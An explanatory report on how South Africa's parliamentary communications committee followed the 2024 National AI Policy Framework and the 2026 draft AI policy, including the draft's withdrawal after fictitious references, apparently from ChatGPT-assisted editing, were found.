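# South Africa's parliamentary briefings on the National AI Policy Framework and the draft national AI policy

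## What is the National AI Policy Framework, and what is Parliament's part in it?

South Africa's National AI Policy Framework is a 13-page document from August 2024 in which the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) laid out the themes of a future national policy on artificial intelligence. DCDT, which handles telecommunications, broadcasting, the postal service and the state's digital plans, called the non-binding Framework a first step. The full draft policy came out for public comment on 10 April 2026, and the minister withdrew it 16 days later because its reference list contained fictitious sources. According to DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the country had been on course to join Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia among the few African states with a national AI policy.

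Members of Parliament have followed the policy's development through one committee, which had its first briefing on the Framework in the month it was published. The committee's powers determine how much those meetings could change.

### The committee's powers

A portfolio committee is a multi-party group of members of the National Assembly, the house that voters elect directly, that oversees one government department. In July 2024 the Assembly set each committee's size at 11 members, according to Creamer Media's *National Assembly establishes 30 portfolio committees* (2024). Section 56 of the Constitution, reprinted in ICT Policy Africa's *Chapter 4*, allows a committee to summon anyone to testify on oath, to demand documents, and to require any person or institution to report to it. Committees usually use milder methods, requesting a briefing or making a fact-finding visit, according to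 Parliament of South Africa's *Oversight Reports*. MPs have dealt with AI policy mostly through briefings.

Section 85 of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa* (Acts Online, 1996) gives the President and the Cabinet the job of developing national policy, so a parliamentary committee cannot write a department's policy, and the department does not need the committee's approval for one. The minister relied on that section in the notice that opens the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026).

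So the committee has to rely on putting pressure on the executive. It can make recommendations in a report, which the Assembly usually adopts, but the executive often does not act on them. *Oversight in Parliament* (2025), by the Johannesburg-based Public Affairs Research Institute (PARI), reports that the Speaker's office promised in 2019 to build a "dashboard" for tracking recommendations and still had not done so by March 2025. The budget is a stronger means of pressure. George (2026) explains that the Assembly can ordinarily amend a department's budget only after an oversight committee has examined it in detail and reported. But PARI found that no committee has ever refused to approve a budget, though a few have threatened to.

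If the government introduced an AI bill, however, MPs could work on the text itself. Under the National Assembly's rules, the committee that receives a bill must inquire into it and consider it clause by clause, and may recommend rejecting it or present a redraft.

The meeting format may be one reason a question about AI policy seems to go unanswered in the minutes. Members ask their questions in turn, and the officials then answer them all together. In interviews during the 2019–2024 Parliament, MPs from both the majority party and the opposition told PARI that this was unproductive because the presenter can choose which questions to answer and which to avoid.

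In its report on its work from 2019 to 2024, the Portfolio Committee on Communications and Digital Technologies counted 13 public entities under its oversight, including the struggling public broadcaster and post office. In those five years, it made two oversight visits and received no formal training. It complained that the department had gone through more than 14 ministers in 14 years, and it warned its successors that AI made it urgent for members to be properly equipped. An earlier committee had already sent a telecommunications bill back to the department, partly because members found it too technical to understand.

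### The minister, the chairperson and the record

Solly Malatsi of the Democratic Alliance (DA) had just become minister when the Framework came out. The committee's chairperson is Khusela Sangoni-Diko of the African National Congress (ANC). The two parties are rivals but have shared a coalition, the Government of National Unity, since the 2024 election. The ANC kept most of the committee chairs, 31 by PARI's count, compared with nine for its coalition partners.

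PARI's standing complaint about South African oversight is that governing-party MPs shield their own ministers, sometimes with "sweetheart" questions. This applies less neatly to this committee, because an ANC chairperson has less party reason to protect a DA minister and some reason to be hard on one, although coalition partners also have an interest in keeping the peace. Party rivalry may therefore contribute to sharp exchanges, but that doesn't settle whether the criticism was fair.

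Most of what the public can learn about these meetings comes from the Parliamentary Monitoring Group (PMG). Three civil society organisations set it up in 1995 because, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Reflecting on Parliamentary Democracy and PMG*, the public had no official record of what happened in committees. PMG has been independent since 2009. According to ITWeb, it sends a monitor to every committee meeting to note attendance and write a summary. It also collects the documents officials table and has offered sound recordings since 2007. PMG describes its minutes as detailed but unofficial in Idealist's *Parliamentary Monitoring Group*. The minutes are good evidence of who raised what and how officials responded, but weaker evidence of exact words, which a monitor has usually condensed.

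### From discussion document to possible law

The process began before the Framework, when DCDT launched an AI discussion document at a government summit on 5 April 2024. Mzekandaba (2024) collected reactions in *South Africa's draft AI strategy needs more work, say pundits*. The lawyer Lucien Pierce called the document convoluted, said it lacked clear deliverables and made nobody responsible for them, and wanted the department to rework it before anyone commented. Johan Steyn, who runs an AI advisory site, thought it was comprehensive and well thought through, but academic in places.

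DCDT followed it with the Framework four months later. It planned to take comments, write a draft policy and submit the draft for approval within government. According to Acts Online's *Draft National Policy on Artificial Intelligence Progresses to Economic Cluster* (2026), the draft goes to the economic cluster, then a Cabinet cluster committee, then the Cabinet itself. Clusters are groups of related departments that consider a policy before the full Cabinet does. Once the Cabinet agrees, the department publishes the draft for public comment in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal. The comment period for the 2026 draft was 60 days. The department then revises the text and submits a final policy to the Cabinet.

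Even a final policy would not be law. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes the draft as a roadmap of principles and priorities meant to inform later legislation, regulation and guidance for particular sectors. Bhagattjee and Stephens (2024), in *An initial step to establish an AI policy and regulatory framework*, expected the government to adopt the policy as a white paper, a formal statement of its position, and to base any regulatory instruments or new statute on that paper. An AI Act would need a bill, which would go to Parliament.

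The Framework describes its own version of this sequence, a "policy making life cycle" with four phases: formulation, adoption, implementation, and monitoring and evaluation. The law firm Michalsons places the Framework itself in the formulation phase. For the adoption phase, DCDT lists the bodies that must approve a policy. The list includes the ministerial clusters, the Cabinet and the Forum of South African Directors-General (the civil servants who head departments), but not Parliament.

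### What the Framework contains

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* argues that AI could bring growth and better public services, but that without a coherent policy, risks such as job displacement, privacy concerns and ethical dilemmas might overshadow those benefits. It also argues that a national policy would give industries such as health care, education and finance a common base for their own AI strategies, and give regulators a settled direction before they start writing rules.

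DCDT used the Futures Triangle for its problem statement. This planning method, associated with the futurist Sohail Inayatullah, treats the plausible future as the outcome of three forces.

The "push of the present" covers trends already under way: fast technical progress, the economy's need for growth, public demand for better services, and other countries' moves to govern AI. DCDT calls these factors quantitative but gives no figures for the four it lists. The "pull of the future" is the country the department wants, with less unemployment, fairer access to services, sustainable development and a leading position in African AI. The "weight of the past" covers what the department sees as obstacles to that future: unequal access to technology and education, inequalities left by historical injustice, bureaucratic inertia, and laws that may not keep up.

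The method then compares the forces in pairs. Push and pull together create momentum for a policy. Comparing push with weight leads to the most concrete conclusion, that the country must invest in basic digital infrastructure if AI is to reach people who lack such infrastructure. Comparing pull with weight leads to a call for targeted spending on education and infrastructure, along with regulatory reform. This is a reasonable way to organise a problem, but it doesn't rank the obstacles or show what the government should do first if it can't afford everything. The Framework comes closest to setting a priority when it remarks that investment should go initially to education and digital infrastructure.

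Twelve "strategic pillars" follow:

1. **Talent:** put AI into curricula from basic education to university, and run specialised training with industry.
2. **Digital infrastructure:** build supercomputing capacity and invest in 4G, 5G and fibre networks.
3. **Research and innovation:** set up AI research centres and support research and start-ups with money and incentives.
4. **Public sector:** use AI in state administration and services, with guidelines for doing so ethically.
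5. **Ethical guidelines:** write guidance for responsible AI that fits human rights principles and existing law.
6. **Privacy:** strengthen data protection law and standardise how public bodies and companies generate and use data.
7. **Safety and security:** protect AI systems with cybersecurity measures and develop ways to identify and reduce risks.
8. **Transparency and explainability:** promote systems whose decisions people can understand, and run public awareness campaigns.
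9. **Fairness:** find and reduce bias, and train systems on data that represent all demographic groups.
10. **Human control:** keep people involved in critical decisions, especially where generative AI (software that produces text or images) is at work.
11. **Professional responsibility:** create a code of conduct for AI professionals and teach them ethics.
12. **Cultural and human values:** build AI that serves well-being, equality and the environment, and involve a wide range of people in making policy.

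The framework's contents page stops at the ninth pillar, which probably explains why Hypertext's *Choice insights from South Africa’s incoming AI policy* (2024) counted nine pillars, while the OECD's *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2026) counts twelve. The pillars also overlap considerably. Bias comes up under ethics, explainability and fairness, and ethics training could as easily be placed under talent.

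### What it leaves open

The Framework mentions regulators but doesn't say which body would regulate AI, or whether the country needs a new one. On legal force, the department says only that the eventual policy will be a basis for regulations and "potentially an AI Act". The Framework promises funding for research and start-ups without giving an amount, and sets no dates for the policy or for anything under the twelve pillars. It also doesn't say who is responsible for each pillar, although a communications department does not control school curricula, for example. DCDT acknowledged this in the 2026 draft policy, noting that the work would fall under the mandates of many departments and entities.

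The document's own life cycle leaves money, responsibilities, timelines and performance measures to the implementation phase, after adoption. Ashlin Perumall, a lawyer quoted in Polity's *South Africa advances in AI innovation with new national policy framework* (2024), welcomed its human-centred approach but described the policy as at a very early stage. Pierce complained that nobody could tell from the April document who was to deliver what, and almost the same complaint applies to this one. Timcke, Schroeder and Haller also ask for clearer implementation plans in *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework*. The gaps left MPs without the budget and deadlines that a committee normally uses to check a department's work.

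### When it appeared, and when comments were due

Sources disagree about the publication date. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, reported on 14 August 2024 that DCDT had published the Framework and hoped to finish formal consultations by the end of September. That date seems to have been only a target for the consultations, since Polity noted that the department had set no deadline for written comments. On 26 August, lawyers from the firm Bowmans wrote in TechCentral that it was still unclear how and when the process would take place.

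Sources that date the Framework's publication to October differ on the day and the comment deadline. Michalsons says the department "formally" published it on 16 October, with comments due by 22 November. Engineering News' *Deadline looms for comments on framework* and Mondaq's *Disrupt or conform* (2024) both give 25 October and a deadline of 29 November. The OECD gives only the month.

DCDT most likely reissued its August text in the spring with a proper call for comments. The twelve pillars that lawyers at Bowmans summarised in August are the same twelve that Engineering News listed ahead of the November deadline. A week's extension could explain the two closing dates, but not the two October publication dates. In the draft policy, DCDT dates the Framework to August 2024.

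The confusion may have reduced the number of responses the department received. The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla’s input on South Africa’s draft AI policy framework* includes a complaint that the document was not readily accessible to the public. DCDT eventually counted 32 submissions.

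## What did MPs hear and ask in 2024 and 2025?

This report does not document the questions MPs asked at the August 2024 briefing. The briefing probably took place in the week of 19 August, soon after the Framework came out. Creamer Media's *Happening in Parliament this week* (2024) reports that MPs returned from constituency work that week. The committee had set aside its next meeting, on 27 August, for the public broadcaster, according to the programme in Polity's *Happening in Parliament this week* (2024).

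AI was not on the agenda for the meetings that followed. The Parliamentary Monitoring Group's *Daily Schedule for 2024-08-26* (2024) lists the post office rescue plan, an 89.5 million rand fraud at the state-owned Postbank, six months of departmental spending, and the troubled State Information Technology Agency (SITA), which supplies IT to the government.

### The October 2024 report

The committee reviewed the department's performance from October 2023 to March 2024 in a report dated 22 October 2024, printed in Parliament of South Africa's *Announcements, Tablings and Committee Reports* (2024). DCDT had planned more "Artificial Intelligence Hubs" at universities, but delays in approving them had left one of its programmes 4.3 million rand, or 8.8%, below its projected spending by the end of December. The Central University of Technology was ready to launch its hub, but the Durban University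 of Technology and the University of Venda were not. Funding for KwaZulu-Natal and Stellenbosch depended on the minister's approval.

The committee knew about this work before it met the department on 10 September. According to the South African Government's *Communications and Digital Technologies and GCIS brief Parliament on expenditure* (2024), it was expecting a report on the launch of two AI centres of excellence, which would become part of the Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa. But none of the committee's observations or its 21 recommendations to the minister mentioned AI.

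The committee understandably left out the Framework, since the period under review ended before DCDT had published even its April discussion document. The figures members had did show the delays to the hubs. The committee complained about the delay to another policy, a white paper on audio-visual services, and told the minister to send an update, but it did not do the same for the hubs. This was a performance report, separate from the committee's annual budgetary review, so it can't show everything the committee had to say about AI that month.

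The report also shows that the department was short of staff for policy work in general. At the end of December 2023, its policy and research programme had eight empty posts, a vacancy rate of 27.6%. The committee's first recommendation was that the minister or his deputy be available for future meetings.

### The July 2025 budget debate

The National Assembly debated the department's budget on 11 July 2025, in a session that lasted less than two hours. Deputy Minister Mondli Gungubele was the only speaker to directly address the AI policy. According to Parliament of South Africa's *Proceedings of Miniplenary Session* (2025), he said the department would finalise the policy that financial year and submit it to the Cabinet for approval, with implementation to follow.

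Gungubele's deadline, the end of South Africa's financial year, fell on 31 March. The Framework contained no deadline. His was ambitious, because most of the approval process still lay ahead. He did not say how long any of the steps would take or what implementation would cost. He also promised to train 30,000 government employees in digital literacy, cybersecurity and AI, with help from companies including Microsoft and Google, but he presented this as a skills programme and did not connect it to the policy.

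Malatsi spoke twice and did not mention the policy. He went through the funding for the communications regulator, the broadcaster, the post office and rural broadband, but gave no amount for AI policy. He mentioned AI only once, when he cited Microsoft's commitment to spend 5.4 billion rand on cloud and AI infrastructure by 2027.

Three MPs brought up AI, none of them to ask about the Framework:

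- **Khusela Sangoni-Diko (ANC)**, the committee's chairperson, said that the country's communications laws dated from before AI and cloud computing. The unrevised transcript has her saying that the country cannot regulate AI or digital platforms "without data legislation". Given the sentence before it, she may well have said "with outdated legislation".
- **E. Hendricks (Patriotic Alliance)** wanted schools to teach AI, and saw uses for it in personalised learning, medical diagnosis and fighting crime. Teaching AI in schools was already part of the Framework's first pillar, but he did not refer to it.
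- **W. M. Thring (African Christian Democratic Party)** said that the department's plans for digital government needed "ethical AI governance", along with strong cybersecurity and meaningful participation. This came closest to the subject of the policy, but it was a single phrase in a speech mostly about mismanagement, particularly at SITA.

Nobody took up Gungubele's promise, partly because members gave timed speeches and only three MPs spoke after him. Much of the debate was about other disputes, including the state of the post office and whether the minister was changing black economic empowerment rules to let Elon Musk's satellite company Starlink into the country. In his closing reply, Malatsi defended the rule change and talked about data prices.

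Sangoni-Diko's main complaint was that the sector still had no single coherent vision, despite three earlier sets of plans and recommendations for the digital economy, which she named. The AI Framework was not among them, but the complaint would apply equally to it if the department never turned it into a policy. Another MP, S. G. Vilakazi, objected that too many of the department's performance indicators counted outputs such as frameworks and reports instead of outcomes. This criticism was also general, but publishing an AI framework is the kind of target it describes.

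MPs also disagreed about how much pressure they could apply through the budget. Vilakazi welcomed the department's agreement to include the committee's changes in its strategic plan, annual performance plan and budget. S. Thambo of the Economic Freedom Fighters, which opposed the budget, thought conditional support was a mistake because MPs would have no recourse if the department ignored the conditions. Neither was talking about AI, and nobody in the debate made support for the budget conditional on the AI deadline, so even the weaker pressure Vilakazi described did not apply to that deadline.

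### The September 2025 planning workshop

At a planning workshop on 2 and 3 September 2025, the committee identified outdated legislation as one of the main problems. In a statement published afterwards by the Parliament of South Africa, it said that communications laws designed for an analogue era did not suit AI, e-commerce, the internet of things and blockchain. SAnews' *Moves to modernise communications legislation* (2025) reported that the committee promised to fast-track new laws and would prioritise this work over the following few weeks.

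This commitment concerned communications law, with AI as one example of why the law needed to change. The committee was concerned that old legislation was holding back the broadcaster, the post office, Postbank and the state signal distributor, Sentech. New communications laws might affect some uses of AI, but they would not settle the questions the Framework had left open, such as who should regulate AI.

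### What the department was saying elsewhere

DCDT could also get advice on the policy from an AI expert advisory council, which it had set up in April 2024, according to Engineering News. The public could email comments on the Framework directly to the department. Madondo's *The National AI Policy Framework* gives the email addresses of two officials, Dumisani Sondlo and Mlindi Mashologu, who also presented the work to outside audiences.

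Sondlo, then acting director for information society evaluation and impact assessment, spoke at an industry conference in Johannesburg in February 2025. ITWeb (2025) reported from the event that, after months of collecting and reviewing public input, the Framework would go for "official evaluation" that April as part of a gazetted process. Officials admitted that work remained. Sondlo also told delegates that the department would not have "politicians dictate how things need to be done" and had taken its questions directly to stakeholders. He was probably contrasting public consultation with a policy imposed from above, and may not have been aiming the remark at Parliament.

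"Official evaluation" could have meant either a review inside government or publication in the Government Gazette for comment. If Sondlo meant publication, the department was a year late.

Gungubele launched a National AI Stakeholder Forum in Pretoria in 2025. South African Government's *Communications and Digital Technologies on launch of national AI stakeholder forum* says the department brought together researchers, engineers, ethicists, public servants and business leaders to "co-create a shared vision". Mkize, writing for the Tshwane University of Technology about what appears to be the same event, reports that Gungubele compared AI to electricity and the internet, as a general-purpose technology that could transform health, education and public services. The department was already discussing its "Draft National AI Policy" in public, months before it published a draft for comment. Mkize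 quotes it describing the policy as a way to keep sovereign control over AI development and give South Africa a credible role in international AI governance.

On 18 September, about two weeks after the committee's workshop, Mashologu, the deputy director-general leading work on the policy, gave a talk to people in agriculture. According to his slides, *Artificial Intelligence Fertilizing the Agricultural Sector* (Mashologu, 2025), he planned to cover how the department had written the policy, what it contained, the "regulatory ecosystem" and what would happen next. The policy was evidently developed enough by then for officials to explain it to people outside the department.

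The department missed the deadline Gungubele had given the Assembly. When the financial year ended on 31 March 2026, it had not even published the draft policy for comment. It had already told the committee in February 2026 that it expected to complete the process in the 2027/2028 financial year, ITWeb reported.

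## How did the Framework become a draft policy, and what did MPs ask in February 2026?

### From the Framework to the Cabinet

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) based the draft policy on the Framework, 32 submissions about it and consultations within government. It names 28 of the submitters in the draft's reference list, which is unreliable in other respects. They include Microsoft, Huawei and Kaspersky, industry associations for banks, insurers and mobile operators, the City of Cape Town, and the Information Regulator, which enforces data protection law. None of the 28 is a trade union, although job losses later became one of the main worries about the policy. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out Mozilla, which published its comments on the Framework.

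DCDT doesn't explain what the submitters wanted or what it changed in response. Some of their disagreements may appear directly in the text. It recommends partnerships with international cloud providers, then argues for investing in local infrastructure in a paragraph that begins "A contrary view is".

The draft policy's structure was in place by September 2025. The slides Mashologu prepared for his agriculture talk that month list six pillars divided into 14 "building blocks", almost exactly as in the published draft. The main difference is that DCDT later renamed "AI for Economic Transformation" as "AI for Inclusive Growth and Job Creation". According to the slides, the policy would go to the next Cabinet meeting, but the Cabinet did not approve it for another six months.

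By February 2026 the draft had passed its socio-economic impact assessment, the government's required check of a proposed policy's likely costs, benefits and risks. All the clusters of directors-general had also agreed to it, according to Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026). This committed them to little, because they were only agreeing that the draft should go to the Cabinet and then out for comment. Still, the law firm took their agreement as a sign of broad support across departments, which is plausible. DCDT gave no overall cost for the policy in the published text, so readers can't tell what the assessment found about affordability.

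The Cabinet approved the draft for public comment on 25 March 2026, a decision "combined with" a special sitting on 1 April, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). DCDT published the draft in the Government Gazette on 10 April and gave the public until 10 June to comment.

### What officials told the committee

Officials briefed the committee on 24 February, about six weeks before the draft policy was published. Unless the department had shared the text privately, members could only question the officials' description of it.

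Accounts of the meeting differ on who gave the presentation. *Timeline for SA's national AI policy revealed* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes Mashologu, while TechCentral attributes the presentation to Alfred Mmoto, the deputy director-general for policy development and strategy. Both men may have spoken.

Mashologu's case for the policy was mainly about who benefits from AI and who bears its risks. He said that AI was "distributed unevenly" and that the country needed to level the playing field through "intergenerational equity". His September slides define that term as sharing AI's benefits and harms fairly between present and future generations, but the unevenness he described to MPs is between people alive now. He also argued that the policy would support inclusive growth and strengthen the government's ability to regulate and adopt AI. Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the department's director-general,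 told members that AI's benefits outweighed its risks and that job losses were the main risk.

Mashologu said work had started in 2020. For the Framework, the department had compared strategies from the Netherlands, Chile, Thailand, Norway and Rwanda, and looked at the EU AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. Broadcast Media Africa (2026) dates the benchmarking to July 2024, only a month before the Framework came out. It's hard to see what the department took from the five countries, because the published draft doesn't mention any of them. It cites other models, including Singapore's start-up accelerators and Canada's Strategic Innovation Fund.

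Baker McKenzie reports that officials presented five pillars, and TechCentral adds some of the detail:

1. **Capacity and talent development:** train people through education and industry, and expand computing power and connectivity.
2. **Responsible governance:** guard against data misuse, cyberattacks, misinformation and deepfakes.
3. **Ethical and inclusive AI:** train systems on data that represent South Africa's population, and hold developers to account for harm.
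4. **Cultural preservation and global integration:** digitise indigenous knowledge, music and art, and develop models for languages with few speakers.
5. **Human-centred deployment:** keep people overseeing decisions such as applications for government services, instead of leaving them to a "black box".

The published draft has a sixth pillar, on growth and jobs. Broadcast Media Africa also reported six pillars in a presentation the department gave at a streaming conference the day after the briefing. Baker McKenzie mentions small businesses and economic growth under the first pillar, so either the officials or the firm's lawyers probably merged two pillars. TechCentral's figure of "14 pillars" evidently refers to the building blocks.

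Mashologu said in some instances no single entity would regulate AI. The Independent Communications Authority of South Africa (ICASA), which regulates telecommunications and broadcasting, would be one of several regulators. The department had also spoken to the Information Regulator and others about which areas each would cover. It wanted one overarching policy, with separate strategies for each sector, because the risks of AI differ between, for example, health care and banking. Baker McKenzie understood this as a decision not to create a single AI regulator.

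None of the press or law-firm accounts mentions a new regulator, although Mashologu's slides had included an "AI Ethics Board & Regulatory Authority" five months earlier.

He expected the Cabinet to approve the draft in March, with public comment to follow. The department would finalise the policy in the 2026/27 financial year and complete the regulations and guidelines by 2027/28. His September slides had put implementation in 2026/27, so the timetable had slipped by about a year.

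### What MPs asked

Mzekandaba lists most of the MPs' concerns without naming who raised them, and reports direct replies to only a few. Officials had touched on some of the other concerns in their presentation.

| MPs' concern | Reported answer |
|---|---|
| Delay, and whether the department could finish before 2027/28 | Mashologu would try to finalise the policy by the middle of 2026/27. Jordan-Dyani agreed that the dates needed review. |
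| Lack of skills | The department was working with public vocational colleges and would build the skills that industry identified. |
| Jobs, including a call for a comprehensive job impact assessment | Jordan-Dyani pointed to digital skills training. No reply on the assessment. |
| Data residency (where organisations store data) | None |
| Regulatory oversight and accountability | In the presentation: several regulators would share the work, and developers could be "taken to task" for harm. |
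| Public awareness during the consultation | None |
| Discrimination and digital inclusion | In the presentation: training data should cover all the country's demographic groups. |
| Ethics of AI in crime detection | None |
| Whether regulation would stifle innovation | South Africa would take a middle course. |

These reports are short, so a missing answer doesn't prove that officials gave none.

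Mashologu's reply about delay was optimistic. The middle of the financial year falls at the end of September, less than four months after comments were due to close. In that time the department would have had to read the comments, revise the policy and take it back to the Cabinet. Turning the Framework and the 32 submissions on it into a draft had taken 20 months.

The reply on jobs was also incomplete because it lacked the assessment of the effect on jobs that MPs had asked for. Training may help people who lose work, but the department would need that assessment to know whom to train and for what.

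Shaik Imraan Subrathie, chairing the meeting in Sangoni-Diko's place, raised the question about innovation. According to TechCentral, he said people in India believed over-regulation stifled innovation, while the EU took the opposite view. Mmoto replied that the department's benchmarking had also raised concerns about the EU's rules, and that South Africa's approach was "the middle of the road". TechCentral doesn't report which EU rules Mmoto meant.

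Subrathie asked a similar question at an international webinar on 20 May. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026), James Geoghegan, deputy chair of the Irish parliament's AI committee, answered that countries could protect fundamental values without sacrificing innovation, but had to be clear about which lines were non-negotiable. As an example, he said the EU was strengthening protection against online child sexual abuse material. Mmoto did not identify any such lines in the reported answer.

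### The seven bodies in the published draft

Officials were still rewriting the withdrawn draft in November 2026, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026), so its proposals are not government policy. In section 4.6, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies proposed seven new bodies:

- **National AI Commission (or Office):** coordinate the policy, bring interested groups together and monitor progress. It could also house some of the other bodies.
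- **AI Ethics Board:** enforce ethical standards on bias, privacy and fairness.
- **AI Regulatory Authority:** monitor compliance, audit AI systems and issue certifications.
- **AI Ombudsperson Office:** let people challenge decisions made with AI and obtain redress.
- **AI Insurance Superfund:** compensate people or organisations harmed by AI when it is difficult to establish who is liable. The model is the Road Accident Fund, which compensates road accident victims.
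- **National AI Safety Institute:** advance research on AI safety and publish guidelines, working with similar institutes abroad.
- **Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre:** track the efficiency of services across government and society. Although it is on a list of bodies "for regulation of AI", its job would be to use AI, not to regulate it.

Section 4.7 of the draft also contains what officials had told MPs about existing regulators. ICASA would oversee AI in telecommunications and broadcasting, the Information Regulator would deal with privacy, the Competition Commission would handle fairness in digital markets, and financial regulators would cover financial technology. DCDT would coordinate them through a National AI Regulatory Forum.

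The new Regulatory Authority would sit alongside these regulators and work across sectors. For example, if a broadcaster used AI to recommend programmes, ICASA would check whether the recommendations were fair and could require an impact assessment for a high-risk system. The Regulatory Authority could audit the same system for fairness, and the Ethics Board would have input on bias. DCDT does not explain whose decision would prevail if they disagreed. The forum would be an obvious place to settle such a dispute, but the Regulatory Authority is not on its list of members.

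The officials' description was therefore accurate about the existing regulators but left out an important part of the plan, at least as journalists and lawyers reported it. A company reading Baker McKenzie's summary in February would have expected to deal with the regulators it already knew, but under the April draft it might also have needed a certificate from a new one.

Ireland has a simpler version of this arrangement. Geoghegan told the May webinar that 15 sectoral regulators there would enforce the EU AI Act, with a new AI Office providing coordination and expertise. In the South African draft, the Commission and the forum coordinate, and the Regulatory Authority is an additional body with its own audit role.

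An argument for adding to the existing system is that current legislation has gaps. Sangoni-Diko told the same webinar that her committee had found them in laws including the Protection of Personal Information Act and the Cybercrimes Act, which she said were not designed for harms such as algorithmic bias, automated decisions and synthetic content. The gap may be narrower for automated decisions, since the drafters cite section 71 of the Protection of Personal Information Act as a useful tool for dealing with them. Gaps in the law also don't by themselves justify seven new bodies, because Parliament could give existing regulators more powers.

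The technology investor Stafford Masie objected that the policy put governance ahead of investment in infrastructure, TechCentral reports. DCDT did cover supercomputing, data centres and broadband in section 9.1.2, but it promised money for infrastructure in section 4.4 without giving an amount. The new institutions would also need funding, and the department planned to start designing and funding them only in the second year of implementation.

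### How far the draft answered MPs' concerns

The draft's explanatory note schedules the final policy for "Year 1 (2025/26)", a financial year that had ended ten days before publication. MPs had been told at the briefing to expect a final policy by the end of 2026/27 and sector strategies from 2027/28, and Fasken's *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment* (2026) gives those dates instead.

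**Jobs and skills.** Section 9.1.1 contains a plan for a national AI skills strategy covering schools, vocational colleges, universities and adult learning. DCDT also promised research into AI's effect on jobs, particularly in finance, agriculture, mining and logistics, and a strategy to help workers change occupations. The research comes close to the assessment MPs wanted, but it has no deadline and would follow the policy instead of informing it.

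At an industry conference on 22 April, Mashologu accepted that some displacement would happen and said the question was how to help people move into other roles. In ITWeb's *South Africa's draft AI policy puts 'jobs first' amid automation shift* (2026), Bruce von Maltitz, chief executive of 1Stream, objected that requiring a human "in the loop" would not save jobs, because a call centre could replace 999 of its 1,000 agents and keep one to satisfy the rule. This is a good argument against using human oversight to protect jobs, but section 9.6.1 presents oversight mainly as a matter of safety and accountability. Section 9.1.1 already includes the retraining von Maltitz called for, though neither section has a budget.

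The draft policy leaves data residency unresolved and does not specify which data, if any, must stay in South Africa. Section 9.1.2 proposes using foreign cloud services, then sets out the opposing view that this would endanger sensitive data. Section 9.3.2 calls for both easier cross-border transfers and protection of the country's "data sovereignty".

Under section 7.1, any institution using AI would have to name an official or entity accountable for it, and high-risk systems, such as those used in law enforcement, would have to produce outputs that people could understand. Section 9.4.1 promises specific guidelines for law enforcement, but section 5.1 raises the concern that strict ethical rules could slow useful deployment there. The draft does not list any police uses of AI that the government would ban.

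The draft covers discrimination in more detail than the other concerns. Under section 9.4.2, developers would train systems on data representing all demographic groups and often test relevant algorithms for biased results. People with disabilities would take part in discussions about systems that could benefit them. Section 9.4.1 requires gender and human rights assessments for "all AI systems". Taken literally, this includes even spam filters, which is hard to reconcile with section 7.3, where regulation depends on potential harm.

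In section 4.8, DCDT promised campaigns about AI's risks and people's rights, particularly in local languages. Section 9.1.2 adds community AI centres and cheaper internet access for underserved areas. But MPs had asked whether enough people would know about the consultation itself. The notice published with the draft invites written comments by email or post and announces no public hearings.

**Regulation and innovation.** Mmoto's "middle of the road" is hard to find in the text. Section 5 describes four approaches, which emphasise ethics, flexible rules, economic growth or international standards, and concludes that a combination would be ideal. The text includes "regulatory sandboxes", in which start-ups can test products under supervision. Although Mmoto had expressed concern to Subrathie about European rules, section 9.3.1 recommends an approach like the EU AI Act's, with stricter regulation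 for high-risk systems. Section 9.4.1 lists a future AI law only as an "option".

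## Why was the draft withdrawn, and how did MPs respond?

### The withdrawal

The draft had been open for comment for two weeks when the organisation Article One wrote to Malatsi on 24 April 2026 to raise problems with it. The next day, News24 reported that some sources in the draft's reference list did not exist. Experts told News24 that these were probably "hallucinations", plausible details that an AI system had made up. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* mentions both events but doesn't say whether Article One's letter was about the references.

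The 86-page draft had 67 references. News24 identified at least six as fictitious, whereas Mzekandaba (2026) writes of "as many as six" in *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy*. The department later asked an expert panel to authenticate the whole list, so the count could still rise. Some entries cited academic journals that don't exist, and according to The Citizen some of the authors don't exist either, which anyone looking up the entries could have discovered.

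Daily News (2026) reports that Sangoni-Diko, the committee's chairperson, told Malatsi on social media to drop the "counter-productive grandstanding" and withdraw the draft before he lost more credibility. Malatsi withdrew it on 26 April, after the department's enquiries confirmed the story. In a statement published by SAnews, he said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's integrity.

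The formal withdrawal took nearly seven more weeks. On 5 June the Minister in the Presidency, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, announced that the Cabinet had approved it. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) quotes her as saying that this would allow a rework, so that the policy would set national standards for the ethical use of AI. ITWeb reported that Malatsi's notice appeared in the Government Gazette on 12 June and withdrew the draft "in its entirety" from that date. The comment period had closed two days earlier, so the draft formally stayed open for comment for the full 60 days, although Malatsi had disowned it after 16.

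### The ANC's demands and the minister's letter

On 28 April, Shaik Imraan Subrathie, whip of the study group for the committee's ANC MPs, issued the party's *Statement on Minister Malatsi’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It called the affair a "catastrophic failure of critical thinking and accountability". It demanded that Malatsi appear before the committee as soon as possible and explain how the department had reviewed the draft, which officials were responsible and what consequences they would face. It also demanded that the department base the new draft on human expertise and genuine consultation.

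The study group also said it had been close to holding its own public participation process to inform a submission before the June deadline. This would have partly made up for the department's decision to invite only written comments.

The statement's central charge, that nobody had checked the references, turned out to be right. It also described the document as an AI policy "drafted by AI", but department officials later admitted only that staff had used ChatGPT to edit the text.

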